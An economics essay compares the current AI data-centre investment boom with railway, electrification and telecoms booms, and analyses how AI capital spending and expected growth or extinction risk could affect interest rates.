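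Railway shares had lost about 60% of their value by the end of 1849. Spending fell slowly because companies chose to finish half-built lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing. In 1850 they still spent as much as in 1845. Total railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but revenue per mile fell by almost a quarter. The country kept a network of more than 6,600 miles, nearly three times as long as in 1845.

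### American railways and electrification

Estimates for the American railways are much rougher. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts the boom of the early 1870s at 2–3% of GDP. An investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, gives a peak of 6% in 1870. The fund manager Vanguard charts a peak of around 1.3 percentage points, but seems to count only the increase since the start of the boom. Ahamed's range is the most credible of the three because he has written a book about the period.

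The railways sold bonds, many of them to Europeans, and the federal government helped some lines with grants of land. Weaker companies paid high interest rates. The Northern Pacific, which was building through largely unsettled country, offered 7.3% when the US government was borrowing at 5%. In 1873 a financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell railway bonds, and there were not enough buyers for them all. In September the Northern Pacific's banker, Jay Cooke, failed, and a panic followed. Builders laid more than 7,000 miles of track in 1872 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

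The railway boom had no clear effect on interest rates for sound borrowers. The best railway bonds yielded a little over 6% in the early 1870s and less than 4% by 1900. Construction peaked at almost 13,000 miles in 1887, when yields were already much lower than in 1872. Prices were falling over most of this period, so real yields were higher than the quoted ones, though nobody can say exactly by how much. Americans were saving more as the country grew, Europeans were lending, and the federal government ran a surplus every year from 1866 to 1893. It used the money to repay its Civil War debt, which left bondholders with cash to invest elsewhere.

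Electrification in the 1920s is harder to measure, because utilities, factories and households each paid for part of it. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, AI spending already far exceeds electrification's peak as a share of the economy. Yields on the safest corporate bonds fell from 6.1% in 1920 to about 4.6% in 1928, but they had started unusually high because of the inflation that followed the First World War, and the federal government was again repaying debt throughout. The episode is weak evidence that rates can fall during an investment boom, and it doesn't show how far they would have fallen without one.

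### Telecoms and computers in the 1990s

American telecoms companies spent about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of GDP, much of it on fibre-optic networks. Businesses of all kinds also bought computers and software, and total IT investment reached almost 5% of GDP that year. Apricitas describes the AI boom as dwarfing the broadband boom because it compares AI with the networks alone, while Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS compare it with all IT investment and find it half the size of the dot-com boom.

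Ordinary companies bought their computers largely out of profits, while the new telecoms carriers borrowed, often at high interest rates because lenders considered them risky. By 2000 the carriers were issuing nearly half of new high-yield bonds, up from about 15% in 1997. Telecoms firms owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash.

The US Treasury first sold inflation-protected bonds in January 1997, so real yields from then on can be read directly from its auctions. The 1993 figure is a cruder measure, calculated by subtracting that year's inflation from the ordinary ten-year yield.

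| Date | Ten-year real Treasury yield |
|---|---|
| 1993 | about 2.9% |
| January 1997 | 3.4% |
| January 1999 | 3.9% |
| January 2000 | 4.3% |
| January 2002 | 3.5% |
| July 2003 | 2.0% |

Real yields rose by roughly 1.4 percentage points during the boom and then fell by more than two. Yields on inflation-protected bonds probably overstate real interest rates a little in the first few years, because the bonds were new and hard to trade, and investors wanted extra compensation for that.

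The rise might have been larger without extra saving from the federal government and from abroad. Private investment, including housing, rose from about 14% of GDP in 1993 to about 20% in 2000. Over the same period, the federal budget went from a deficit of 3.8% of GDP to a surplus of 2.3%, and foreigners' net lending to the United States rose from a little over 1% of GDP to almost 4%. Together these changes supplied nearly nine points of GDP, more than the six-point rise in investment, and the excess made up for households saving less as their shares rose in value.

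The federal surplus freed up money for companies through the bond market. From 1997 to 2001 the Treasury reduced its debt to the public by about $450 billion, and in 2000 it bought back some long-term bonds before they were due. Investors who had held Treasuries needed something else to buy, and companies were eager to sell them bonds and shares. Part of the surplus came from the boom itself, since taxes on capital gains and high salaries brought in much more than forecasters had expected. Foreign money arrived partly because of the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and Russia's default in 1998, which made the United States look like a safer place to invest.

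Foreign capital hurt American exporters because foreigners had to buy dollars to buy American assets, which made the dollar stronger and American goods more expensive abroad. Home building held up well and consumption grew, so the main adjustment in spending was a fall in net exports.

After share prices peaked in March 2000, investment fell and a recession began the following year. Twenty-three telecoms companies went bankrupt, ending with WorldCom in 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. In the earlier booms that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, GDP growth was on average more than a percentage point lower in the year after a boom ended than during it. They find little evidence that booms, even those driven by new technology, raised growth over the following five years.

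### Rails, fibre and chips

Rails and fibre last for decades, but AI chips may be worth little after about five years. This difference matters for interest rates.

Higher interest rates discourage investment in chips less than investment in railways, because chips lose value faster. If a railway loses 2.5% of its value a year and its owner pays 5% interest, its user cost of capital (depreciation plus interest) is 7.5%, and one more point of interest raises that cost by 13%. For a chip that loses 20% a year, the user cost is 25%, and the same extra point raises it by only 4%. A company buying chips has less reason to cut back when rates rise, so other borrowers have to cut back more. In 1847 the railways did much of the cutting back themselves, but they were short of cash as well as facing high rates, and an AI developer that relies on lenders could also run short. The buildings and power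 lines around the chips last much longer, so a whole data centre lies somewhere between the two examples.

AI data centres also differ from railways in how much spending they need once building stops. Britain cut its railway spending by more than two thirds between 1847 and 1850 and still carried more passengers every year. Owners of AI data centres would have to keep replacing much of their equipment just to maintain capacity. A successful AI boom could therefore keep demand for capital high long after the first wave of construction, and interest rates might not fall back as they did after 1847. If the boom failed, it would leave behind less of lasting use than the railways did.

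The American government owes much more relative to GDP now than it did in earlier American booms. Federal debt held by the public was about a third of GDP in 2000 and is now about as large as GDP. Britain's national debt was higher still during its 1840s boom, at about 160% of GDP, a legacy of its wars with France. Interest took more than half of tax revenue, yet the government could still borrow long-term at between 3% and 4%.

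Britain's debt was large but hardly growing, and in all three American booms the government was repaying debt by the peak. Today the federal government is borrowing heavily during the boom, so it and the AI companies are both adding to the demand for savings. None of the earlier booms shows what happens to interest rates in that situation.

The monetary system has also changed since 1847, when the Bank of England had to raise rates if it lost gold, whatever the state of the domestic economy. The Federal Reserve does not have to defend a gold reserve and can lend freely in a panic, so rates are unlikely to jump again from 3% to 8% within a year unless inflation forces the Fed to raise them.

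### Interest rates during a boom and after it

Long-term rates rose by less than a simple saving-and-investment calculation would predict. British railway investment rose by about 6% of GDP between 1844 and 1847. At the rate used in the earlier example, 1.2 points for every 2% of GDP, that would raise the real interest rate by about 3.5 points. But the consol yield rose by only about 0.8 points from before the boom to its peak in the panic. Investors under the gold standard expected stable prices in the long run, so this is close to the change in the real yield.

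Some of the difference comes from the idle labour of the early 1840s and from foreign lenders. High yields attracted the Emperor of Russia, for example, who in April 1847 ordered about £4.5 million invested in foreign and domestic securities, much of it in consols. Investors also evidently expected the squeeze to be brief, which limited the rise in long-term yields. The arithmetic applies better to a boom that people expect to last.

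The 1990s fit the arithmetic more closely, with IT investment rising by about 2% of GDP and real yields by 1.4 percentage points. The match is partly a coincidence, because changes in government saving and household spending were also moving rates, in opposite directions. Based on these cases, it is reasonable to expect a large boom to raise long-term real yields by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, although the American railway boom shows that the effect can disappear when saving grows fast enough.

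Safe rates fell after the British boom and after the American boom of the 1990s, within about five years of the peak. The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5% in 2000 to 1% in 2003, and the ten-year real yield ended below its pre-boom level. Part of that fall came from the recession and the Fed's response to it, so weaker demand for capital doesn't explain all of it. But the fall in government yields did little for risky companies. In late 2002, American firms with low credit ratings paid about ten percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow, and many could not borrow at all.

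## How large the share could become

The companies that build most AI data centres are on course to spend more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2027. McKay told Horwich that this would equal about a fifth of total private investment in the United States, which is about $5.5 trillion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a ratio of 4.3% for 2024. Both ratios overstate the American share because they compare worldwide spending with American investment.

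### Forecasts for 2027

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At the end of October the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January. Oracle should add about $65 billion, which would bring the total for the five companies close to $800 billion.

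Official plans for 2027 are vague. Alphabet, for example, has said only that its spending will rise a great deal. Wachter and Wachter therefore estimated each company's spending from its signed contracts, future leases and the capacity it had promised customers. Microsoft's data centre leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Their 2027 estimate for the five companies totals $1.09 trillion.

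Strategists at Goldman Sachs expect the AI giants to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. The market research firm TrendForce also counts ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and forecasts capital spending by its nine companies of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

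The two adjustments from the section on GDP shares give a rough estimate for the United States. Spending of $1.1–1.2 trillion is 3.4–3.7% of US GDP. If 70% of it happens in the United States, and 0.7% of GDP would have gone to computing infrastructure anyway, AI investment comes to 1.7–1.9% of GDP in 2027, about twice its share in early 2026. If only half of the spending happens in the United States, the range falls to 1.0–1.2%. The higher range would exceed the telecoms peak of 2000 but be far below the peak of Britain's railway boom.

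Forecasts have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues projected that American data centre spending would reach 0.8% to 1.3% of GDP within five years. By Epoch AI's measure, which also counts networking equipment, it had already reached 0.8% in the first quarter. TrendForce recently raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

However, part of the increase comes from higher equipment prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that more expensive components are raising the average price of a server rack. Meta gave the same reason when it raised its planned 2026 capital spending by $10 billion.

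Long contracts make a sudden stop in 2027 unlikely. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, which run past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Oracle, by contrast, expects its capital expenditure to fall in its 2029 financial year, which begins in June 2028.

### A rule for the investment share

Company plans are little help in projecting investment beyond 2027, so it is more useful to estimate how much investment a given amount of AI income could support.

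Let *a* be the income of AI capital as a share of GDP. This is what remains of AI revenue after staff, electricity and other running costs. The user cost of that capital is *r* + *d*, where *r* is the owners' required return and *d* the fraction of value lost each year. If the capital earns exactly its user cost, then *a* equals (*r* + *d*) times the stock of AI capital, so the stock as a share of GDP is

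K = a / (r + d)

Each year the owners must replace what the stock has lost, *d* × K. If they also want the stock to grow at a rate *g*, they must add *g* × K. Together these give

AI investment as a share of GDP = a (g + d) / (r + d)

With a required return of 10% and a loss of value of 20% a year, the rule gives the following shares. The last four columns are percentages of GDP.

| AI income (% of GDP) | Growth of the stock | Stock | Replacement | Expansion | Total investment |
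|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 5% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 33.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

Investment in AI capital exceeds the income it earns whenever the stock of that capital grows faster than the required return. In the top row, AI capital earns 2% of GDP and investment in it takes 3.3%, so the other 1.3% has to come from the companies' other businesses, lenders or new shareholders. Any fast-growing business invests more than it earns for a while, so the gap is not in itself a sign of a bubble. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, its second such quarter in a row (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期*).

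Investment depends as much on the growth rate as on AI's income. When growth slows from 30% to 5%, investment halves, even though AI earns as much as before. AI companies could therefore be right about the technology and still cut their spending sharply once they had built most of what they needed.

The rule describes a single moment. If the stock grew by 30% a year while GDP grew by 5% in current dollars, AI's share of income would rise from 2% to 10% in seven or eight years and to the whole of GDP in about eighteen. The stock's growth has to slow well before then, so the 16.7% is not a forecast. The rule also assumes that today's capital already earns its required return, but many data centres are unfinished or only partly in use, and companies build them for the income they expect later.

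The result is less sensitive to the other two numbers. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15% and a loss of value of 25% a year. With their figures the top row falls from 3.3% to 2.8%, and the bottom row from 8.3% to 7.5%.

### What AI earns so far

Nobody publishes figures for the income of AI capital. Cloud providers rent out computing power for both AI and ordinary uses, and Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the largest providers do not report the two separately.

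Growth in cloud revenue gives a rough idea of the income from AI. In the third quarter of 2026 Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion, up 103% in a year, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, up 48%. Their combined revenue was about $26 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase is $105 billion at an annual rate, or 0.3% of US GDP. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, and it omits Amazon's cloud and whatever AI adds to advertising sales. It is also worldwide revenue before running costs, so the income is smaller.

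The companies will soon need far more than this. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five would own about $1.5 trillion more capital at the end of 2027 than they did in 2022. To cover depreciation on that extra capital and earn a 15% return, they would need about $620 billion a year after running costs, or 1.9% of US GDP. Goldman's strategists estimate that the companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. Their figure is lower, probably because breaking even leaves little or nothing for a return.

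Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that, at the prices and usage rates of early 2026, new AI data centres could soon sell services worth about as much as companies are spending to build them. That would easily justify the investment, but only if prices hold up while the five companies' capital more than doubles between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

Recent evidence on demand is mixed. Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in one quarter. But the value of Microsoft's signed but undelivered contracts was flat over the quarter at $677 billion, below what analysts expected, and new commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier. Bookings vary widely from quarter to quarter, so one low figure is weak evidence of a slowdown.

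### Models in which AI does most of the work

In most rich countries more than half of national income goes to workers. If AI did much of their work, part of that income would go to the owners of AI capital instead, and *a* could rise well above 10%. Several growth models cover this case.

The model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) works as a loop:

1. The world spends part of its output on chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms.
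2. Developers use some of the computing power to train AI systems, and more training lets the systems do a larger share of human tasks.
3. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" that carry out those tasks.
4. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips.

In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The model has no separate companies, savers or banks.

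The planner spends heavily on AI long before AI earns much. Investment in computing can exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its level in early 2025. With the default settings, it is 20% from the start, or nearly $20 trillion a year. By comparison, the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast will spend a little under 1% of world output in 2026 on everything they build or buy. AI's current income is too small for the investment rule to produce a 20% share. The planner accepts large early losses because reaching full automation a year sooner is worth trillions of dollars.

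Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the forces interact. It attributes the figure partly to the assumption that AI systems can replace people at every task without extra equipment, whereas many tasks would in practice need robots. Assuming certainty about the future also raises the figure. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an optional setting in which investors learn gradually how much computing power automation requires, and predicts that this would moderate investment.

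Epoch AI published reviews alongside the paper. The economist Ben Golub recommended publication but objected that the model fixes how well human and AI work complement each other. He expects this to change as AI improves, for example when a system that used to assist experts starts to supervise them, and thinks the change could alter the main results.

He also wanted to see what happens when private investors replace the planner. Companies cannot capture all the benefits of their research, so they may invest less than the planner would. But a race in which the winner takes most of the market could make them invest more. Market investment could therefore be higher or lower than the planner's 20%.

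The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the model from the other side. He sees a fatal flaw in its assumptions, which he thinks amount to ignoring AI that is much faster or better than people. Such systems would make early investment even more valuable. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists were startled by another default result, world growth of 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3%.

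A follow-up paper, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), argued that the GATE model still supports much larger AI investment than companies were making at the time. That argument holds if full automation is achievable and investors believe it is. GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, so it is not evidence that this will happen.

Another weakness of GATE is that it treats everything people buy as more or less one good. People who get very cheap software still want homes, meals and medical care. As AI makes some things cheap, spending shifts towards whatever it cannot yet make cheaply, which holds down AI's share of income and therefore the investment it can support.

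Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive the AI sector must become to justify companies' planned spending from 2024 to 2027, assuming that managers invest only when they expect at least to earn the required return. They find that the sector's productivity must rise about 2.7-fold. They then allow for another leap of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They assume 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

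Their scenarios follow this rule. Capital earns a third of the AI sector's output, and *g* is zero once the leaps are over because companies then only replace what wears out.

| Further leaps | AI's share of output | AI capital's income (% of GDP) | Yearly investment | Investment by the rule (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2.7% | $441 billion | 1.7% |
| One | 19% | 6.3% | $1,186 billion | 4.0% |
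| Two | 39% | 12.9% | $3,192 billion | 8.1% |

Even if AI makes no further leaps, it adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 and the spending of 2024–2027 pays off. But investment falls by 60%, from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion a year. Keeping spending at its 2027 level would take at least one more leap.

A leap also causes a temporary surge in investment. If companies could build without delay, a leap in 2029 would raise investment that year to almost $5.8 trillion, more than all private investment in the United States today. Wachter and Wachter consider this unrealistic, so in their main version companies each year close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want.

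Models with slower economic growth give smaller shares. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and the climate, and calculates the rate of AI investment that would make people best off. If AI resembles earlier information technology and income per person grows by 2.1% a year, the best rate is 3.3% of world output in 2100. The best rate rises to 5.1% if AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%.

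Climate policy that holds warming to 2°C raises the best rate for AI on the scale of an industrial revolution to 12.7%, because less climate damage means higher future returns on AI capital. If AI is like earlier information technology, the best rate rises only to 3.7%.

The models' projections differ mainly because of their assumptions about how much human work AI can take over and how soon. Data centres' share of GDP exceeds 10% in scenarios where AI replaces most labour within a few decades, or where AI has an effect on the scale of an industrial revolution and climate policy is strict. If AI is one more useful technology, the share stays between 2% and 4%, a range the United States may approach within a year or two.

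### What could hold investment back

Late deliveries are already limiting what companies can build. In October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Its cash spending in the third quarter was $39.4 billion, below the $45.9 billion analysts had expected, and Alphabet also spent less than forecast. But chip shortages limit the number of machines more than the amount spent, because buyers bid up prices when suppliers cannot make more chips. Data centres' share of GDP can therefore keep rising while computing capacity lags behind.

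The power constraint depends on how much a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion, which implies about 140 gigawatts of AI capacity with no further leaps and about 1,020 with two. The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. They also cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of up to $40 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion, two leaps would require only about 320 gigawatts, because the same spending would buy less capacity.

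The higher cost looks more realistic for current equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a rack that costs $4.5 million to install. Racks of that kind draw roughly 0.13 megawatts, so the cost is about $35 billion per gigawatt. Even so, 320 gigawatts is nearly two thirds of American electricity use. Limits on power supply would not stop AI investment from reaching 2% of GDP, but they would make a share of 8% very hard to reach in the United States by the early 2030s.

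Construction workers are another limit, because companies can import servers but not buildings. Suppose AI investment reached 10% of US GDP, or about $3.2 trillion a year. If buildings account for a quarter of the cost, companies would put up $800 billion of data centres annually, more than a third of current US construction. McKay doubts that AI's productivity gains will make data centres easier to build. Capable robots could change that, but companies would first have to manufacture them, which would compete for some of the same materials.

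These limits slow the build-out more than they cap it, since companies can build power stations and train electricians. But each additional data centre serves less valuable uses than the one before, so the marginal return on capital falls until further expansion is not worth the cost. In Wachter and Wachter's model, only another leap in productivity restarts growth. How often such leaps come is the most important unknown in any long-run projection.

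Cheaper computing can raise or lower the share. If the price of computing halves and customers use three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. So far, demand has grown quickly enough for total spending to rise. Rapid improvement in chips also lowers the value of existing ones, which raises *d* and the income that owners need each year.

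The investment also has to be paid for out of savings. A share of 16.7%, as in the third row of the table, would equal all current US private investment, including housing. To reach it without cutting other investment, Americans would have to consume much less or borrow huge sums from abroad. People who expect AI to make them rich have little reason to save more now, so interest rates would have to rise to persuade them.

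In GATE, a planner chooses how much the economy saves, so people's willingness to save does not limit investment. Wachter and Wachter's investment figures also leave out this limit, because they assume that investors around the world supply any amount of capital at the required return. McKay notes that total private investment has stayed at about the same share of American GDP since 2018 because housing investment has shrunk as AI investment has grown. This suggests that the boom has not yet drawn out much extra saving.

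Shareholders may lose patience with the spending before it reaches any physical limit. Oracle's shares rose as much as 13% on the day in October when it promised lower capital expenditure in 2029 and a $20 billion cap on additional financing before its 2030 financial year. Alphabet's shares fell more than 9% in after-hours trading that evening, when it confirmed plans for much higher spending in 2027. Its revenue and profit had also missed forecasts, so the spending plans account for only part of the fall.

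Data centres' share of US GDP will probably be about 2% over the next few years, though 3% is possible. Reaching 10% would require AI revenue of at least several per cent of GDP and much larger power and construction industries, so it is unlikely before the mid-2030s even if AI progress stays fast.

### The bear case

Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI will become 2.7 times as productive. They infer this gain from how much companies are spending, assuming that the companies are spending wisely, so the estimate cannot show that the spending is wise. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and describe two ways the estimate could be wrong.

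Managers may be too optimistic, as the builders of fibre-optic networks were in the late 1990s. If customers are unwilling to pay for much more AI, the investments lose money, share prices fall, and some companies fail to pay interest on their debts and perhaps go bankrupt. Investment then drops below the level needed to replace old equipment, and the expected gain in GDP shrinks.

The other danger is a race, in which a few companies each invest as if they will dominate the market and together build more than it needs. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as the sole survivor, building only for itself. On that assumption, Amazon's spending makes sense if productivity doubles, while Oracle's requires a sixfold increase. Because every company still needs large gains, a race can explain part of the boom only if managers also expect AI to improve enormously.

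Wachter and Wachter write that if the gains do not arrive, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They add that the boom is visible in investment data but not yet in productivity data. Productivity statistics usually lag new technology by years, so this doesn't show that the gains won't arrive, but the case for the spending still depends on forecasts.

The damage from a bust would depend on when it came. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which temporary optimism raises share prices and pays for investment. If optimism fades early, the economy falls back to its original low level of capital. If it lasts until the capital stock has passed a certain threshold, share prices still drop when optimism fades, but the capital stays in place and remains worth maintaining.

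The threshold is harder to pass with chips than with railways. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the equipment of a company that stopped investing would be worth only about 42% of its original value after three years. Investors would have to stay optimistic until AI earned enough to pay for replacement equipment.

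## Why high returns on AI capital should raise interest rates

Economists who expect AI to raise interest rates usually give two reasons. Companies that can earn a lot from data centres will pay more to borrow, and people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave both in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. He had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate the year before because of higher productivity.

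### High returns and the demand for funds

Advisor Perspectives' *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates* (2024) made the investment argument before most of the borrowing began. An AI boom needs chips, computing power and energy infrastructure, none of them cheap, and real interest rates ought to rise when capital becomes much more productive. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. AI raises the marginal return on capital, which is what the next data centre earns.
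2. Companies borrow and build for as long as that return exceeds their cost of funds.
3. At the old interest rate, savers don't provide enough money for everything companies now want to build, so companies offer them more.
4. Savers who can get more from companies will no longer hold Treasury bonds at the old yield, so safe rates rise too.

The model of the AI sector in Wachter and Wachter suggests how strong the incentive to build could be. It uses a required return of 15% and capital that loses 25% of its value each year, so in normal times companies build until the last dollar of capital brings in 40 cents a year. The income from that last dollar is proportional to (z/K)^(2/3), where z is AI productivity and K is the stock of AI capital. If productivity jumps 2.7-fold before anyone can build more, this income nearly doubles to about 78 cents, a return of more than 50% after depreciation.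 Companies then want to build until K is also 2.7 times as large, which brings the return back to 15%.

AI equipment loses value so quickly that raising the required return from 15% to 16% would cut the capital companies want by less than 4%. Wachter and Wachter's main calculations keep the required return at 15% throughout the boom because they assume an unlimited supply of savings. High returns raise interest rates only if savings are scarce and the returns on additional investment are high. Published profits are weak evidence of those returns.

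### Average and marginal returns

Suppose a cloud company owns data centres that cost $100 billion and earn $25 billion a year after running costs and depreciation, an average return of 25%. Because it signed up the most eager customers first, another $20 billion of data centres would add only $1 billion a year, a marginal return of 5%. The company's average return would still be almost 22% after the expansion, but the expansion would lose money if the company had to borrow at 6%, so it has no reason to bid for funds at that rate.

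Company accounts show average returns, which for a hyperscaler include returns from businesses such as search advertising or online shopping. The best evidence on marginal returns is that companies keep building, which suggests that their managers expect the next data centre to be profitable. That expectation is enough to raise interest rates even if it is too optimistic, because the companies still compete for savings. Higher rates are therefore no evidence that the data centres will earn back their cost.

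High profits can also come from market power. A company that dominates its market has a reason to limit how much computing power it sells, since selling more means cutting the price of what it already sells. Its return on existing capital can therefore be very high while its demand for new capital is modest.

The part of AI investment that becomes Nvidia's profit puts less pressure on interest rates than the part that pays for electricians and steel. If chips sell for far more than they cost to make, a hyperscaler has to borrow more for each data centre, but the extra money goes to Nvidia as profit. Unless Nvidia or its shareholders spend that profit, it is saved and offsets the hyperscaler's extra borrowing.

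### Plentiful saving and safe bonds

Savings have become much less scarce over the past fifty years. In *Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing after years of decline?* (Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution podcast, Rachel explains why he thinks the natural rate has fallen from about 5% in the 1970s to close to zero now. An average worker today expects more than twenty years of retirement, up from about seven in 1970, so people save more. Wealth in the advanced economies has risen over forty years from about three times annual GDP to at least six times.

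Rachel also estimates that each extra percentage point of government debt relative to GDP raises the natural rate by one to two basis points, and that this effect has become smaller over time. If savers absorbed AI capital as easily as government debt, the stock of 6.7% of GDP in the top rows of the investment rule's table would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the natural rate. A stock of 33% of GDP would add 0.3 to 0.7 points.

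These are long-run effects, after savers have had time to adjust. They are much smaller than the 1.2 points in the saving-and-investment example, where savers respond only weakly. The investment argument is therefore strongest while companies are building quickly. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in a podcast recorded in March that companies' demand for money "probably is pushing up interest rates already today" (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

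The link between company returns and Treasury yields is also weak. Savers compare returns after allowing for risk, so if investors come to see AI as riskier, companies can pay more while the government does not. Rachel says safe real rates have fallen by more than the return on productive capital over the past three decades, and he thinks economists have no good explanation for this. In a separate calculation, Wachter and Wachter add risk-averse investors to their model. The safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return shareholders demand rises by about three points, so only around a seventh of the increase in returns reaches safe bonds.

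Safe rates could also rise by more than the return on capital suggests. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca of New York University considers people who expect AI to take over most work. As the newsletter Blockworks summarises it, they race to invest because owning part of the AI systems will be the only way to earn a living. Bonds provide no such stake, so they have to pay more to attract buyers. Maresca has since published a model in which AI lowers the safe rate instead.

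Lower inflation wouldn't necessarily bring yields down either. According to The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, the 1990s showed that new technology can raise real interest rates by more than it lowers the compensation investors want for inflation.

A single leap in productivity raises interest rates for some years but not permanently, because the very high returns last only until companies have built enough capital. In the standard theory, the return on capital then settles at the rate savers demand, which depends on how fast they expect their consumption to grow.

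### Expecting to be richer

Economists usually write the saving argument as an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θγ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much less people value a pleasure if it comes a year later), γ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption. With θ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

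The equation comes from asking what would persuade someone to lend a dollar for a year. For example, a person might consume $100,000 this year and expect to consume $110,000 next year.

1. With θ = 1, a dollar next year is worth 100/110 of a dollar this year, or about 91 cents.
2. Impatience of 1% reduces this to 90 cents.
3. The person therefore lends a dollar only in return for at least $1.11, which is an interest rate of 11%.

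If the rate were lower, people would save less and borrow more until it rose. The table uses impatience of 1% throughout.

| Growth of consumption | Real rate if θ = 0.5 | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Economists have used values of θ from about 0.5 to 5, so the equation gives no precise forecast. But at any value in that range, growth of 10% or more implies real rates far above any that rich countries have had in recent history.

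The risk of extinction has a similar effect. Some AI researchers think that a system much more capable than people, pursuing goals of its own, could kill everyone. Someone who believed there was a 2% chance of this each year would value a promise of repayment next year 2% less, and would want about two points more interest to lend. A yearly risk p adds about p to the rate:

r = ρ + θγ + p

With growth of 1.5% and a yearly risk of 2%, the rate is 4.5%. Good and bad outcomes from AI therefore push interest rates in the same direction, which is unusual for the price of an asset.

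The equation uses growth in consumption, and AI has so far raised investment far more. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that the technology sector produces about 15% of American output but only 7% of what Americans consume. She therefore expects growth led by the sector to move the natural rate less than growth in ordinary consumption would. If the sector's growth sped up by ten percentage points, output would grow 1.5 points faster but consumption only 0.7 points faster, and with θ = 1 the natural rate would rise by 0.7 points.

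Arellano's argument applies mainly to the next few years. Data centres are worth building only if they eventually provide something people want, and savers who look far enough ahead should take that later consumption into account. Her colleague McKay doubts that many do, and told Horwich that few people connect a richer economy with the thought "I'm going to be richer". Americans are saving very little, but the rise in share prices since 2022 explains this more simply than confidence in a distant boom does.

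### The evidence on growth and rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the saving argument to AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. It considers two cases, one in which AI raises the growth of world GDP above 30% a year and one in which AI causes human extinction. With θ = 1, growth of 30% would take the real interest rate to 31%.

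They use interest rates because AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret. Shares become worthless if everyone dies, a government might seize a company that became too powerful, and the most important developer might not be publicly listed. Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and the second effect is larger if θ is above 1.

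They then check whether the link between growth and interest rates holds beyond the simplest model, in which everyone is identical and lives for ever. It holds in models with young workers and retired savers, and in models where people cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs. Being unable to insure lowers the interest rate at every growth rate, but an extra percentage point of growth can still raise the rate by the same amount. The extinction effect holds in all of these models.

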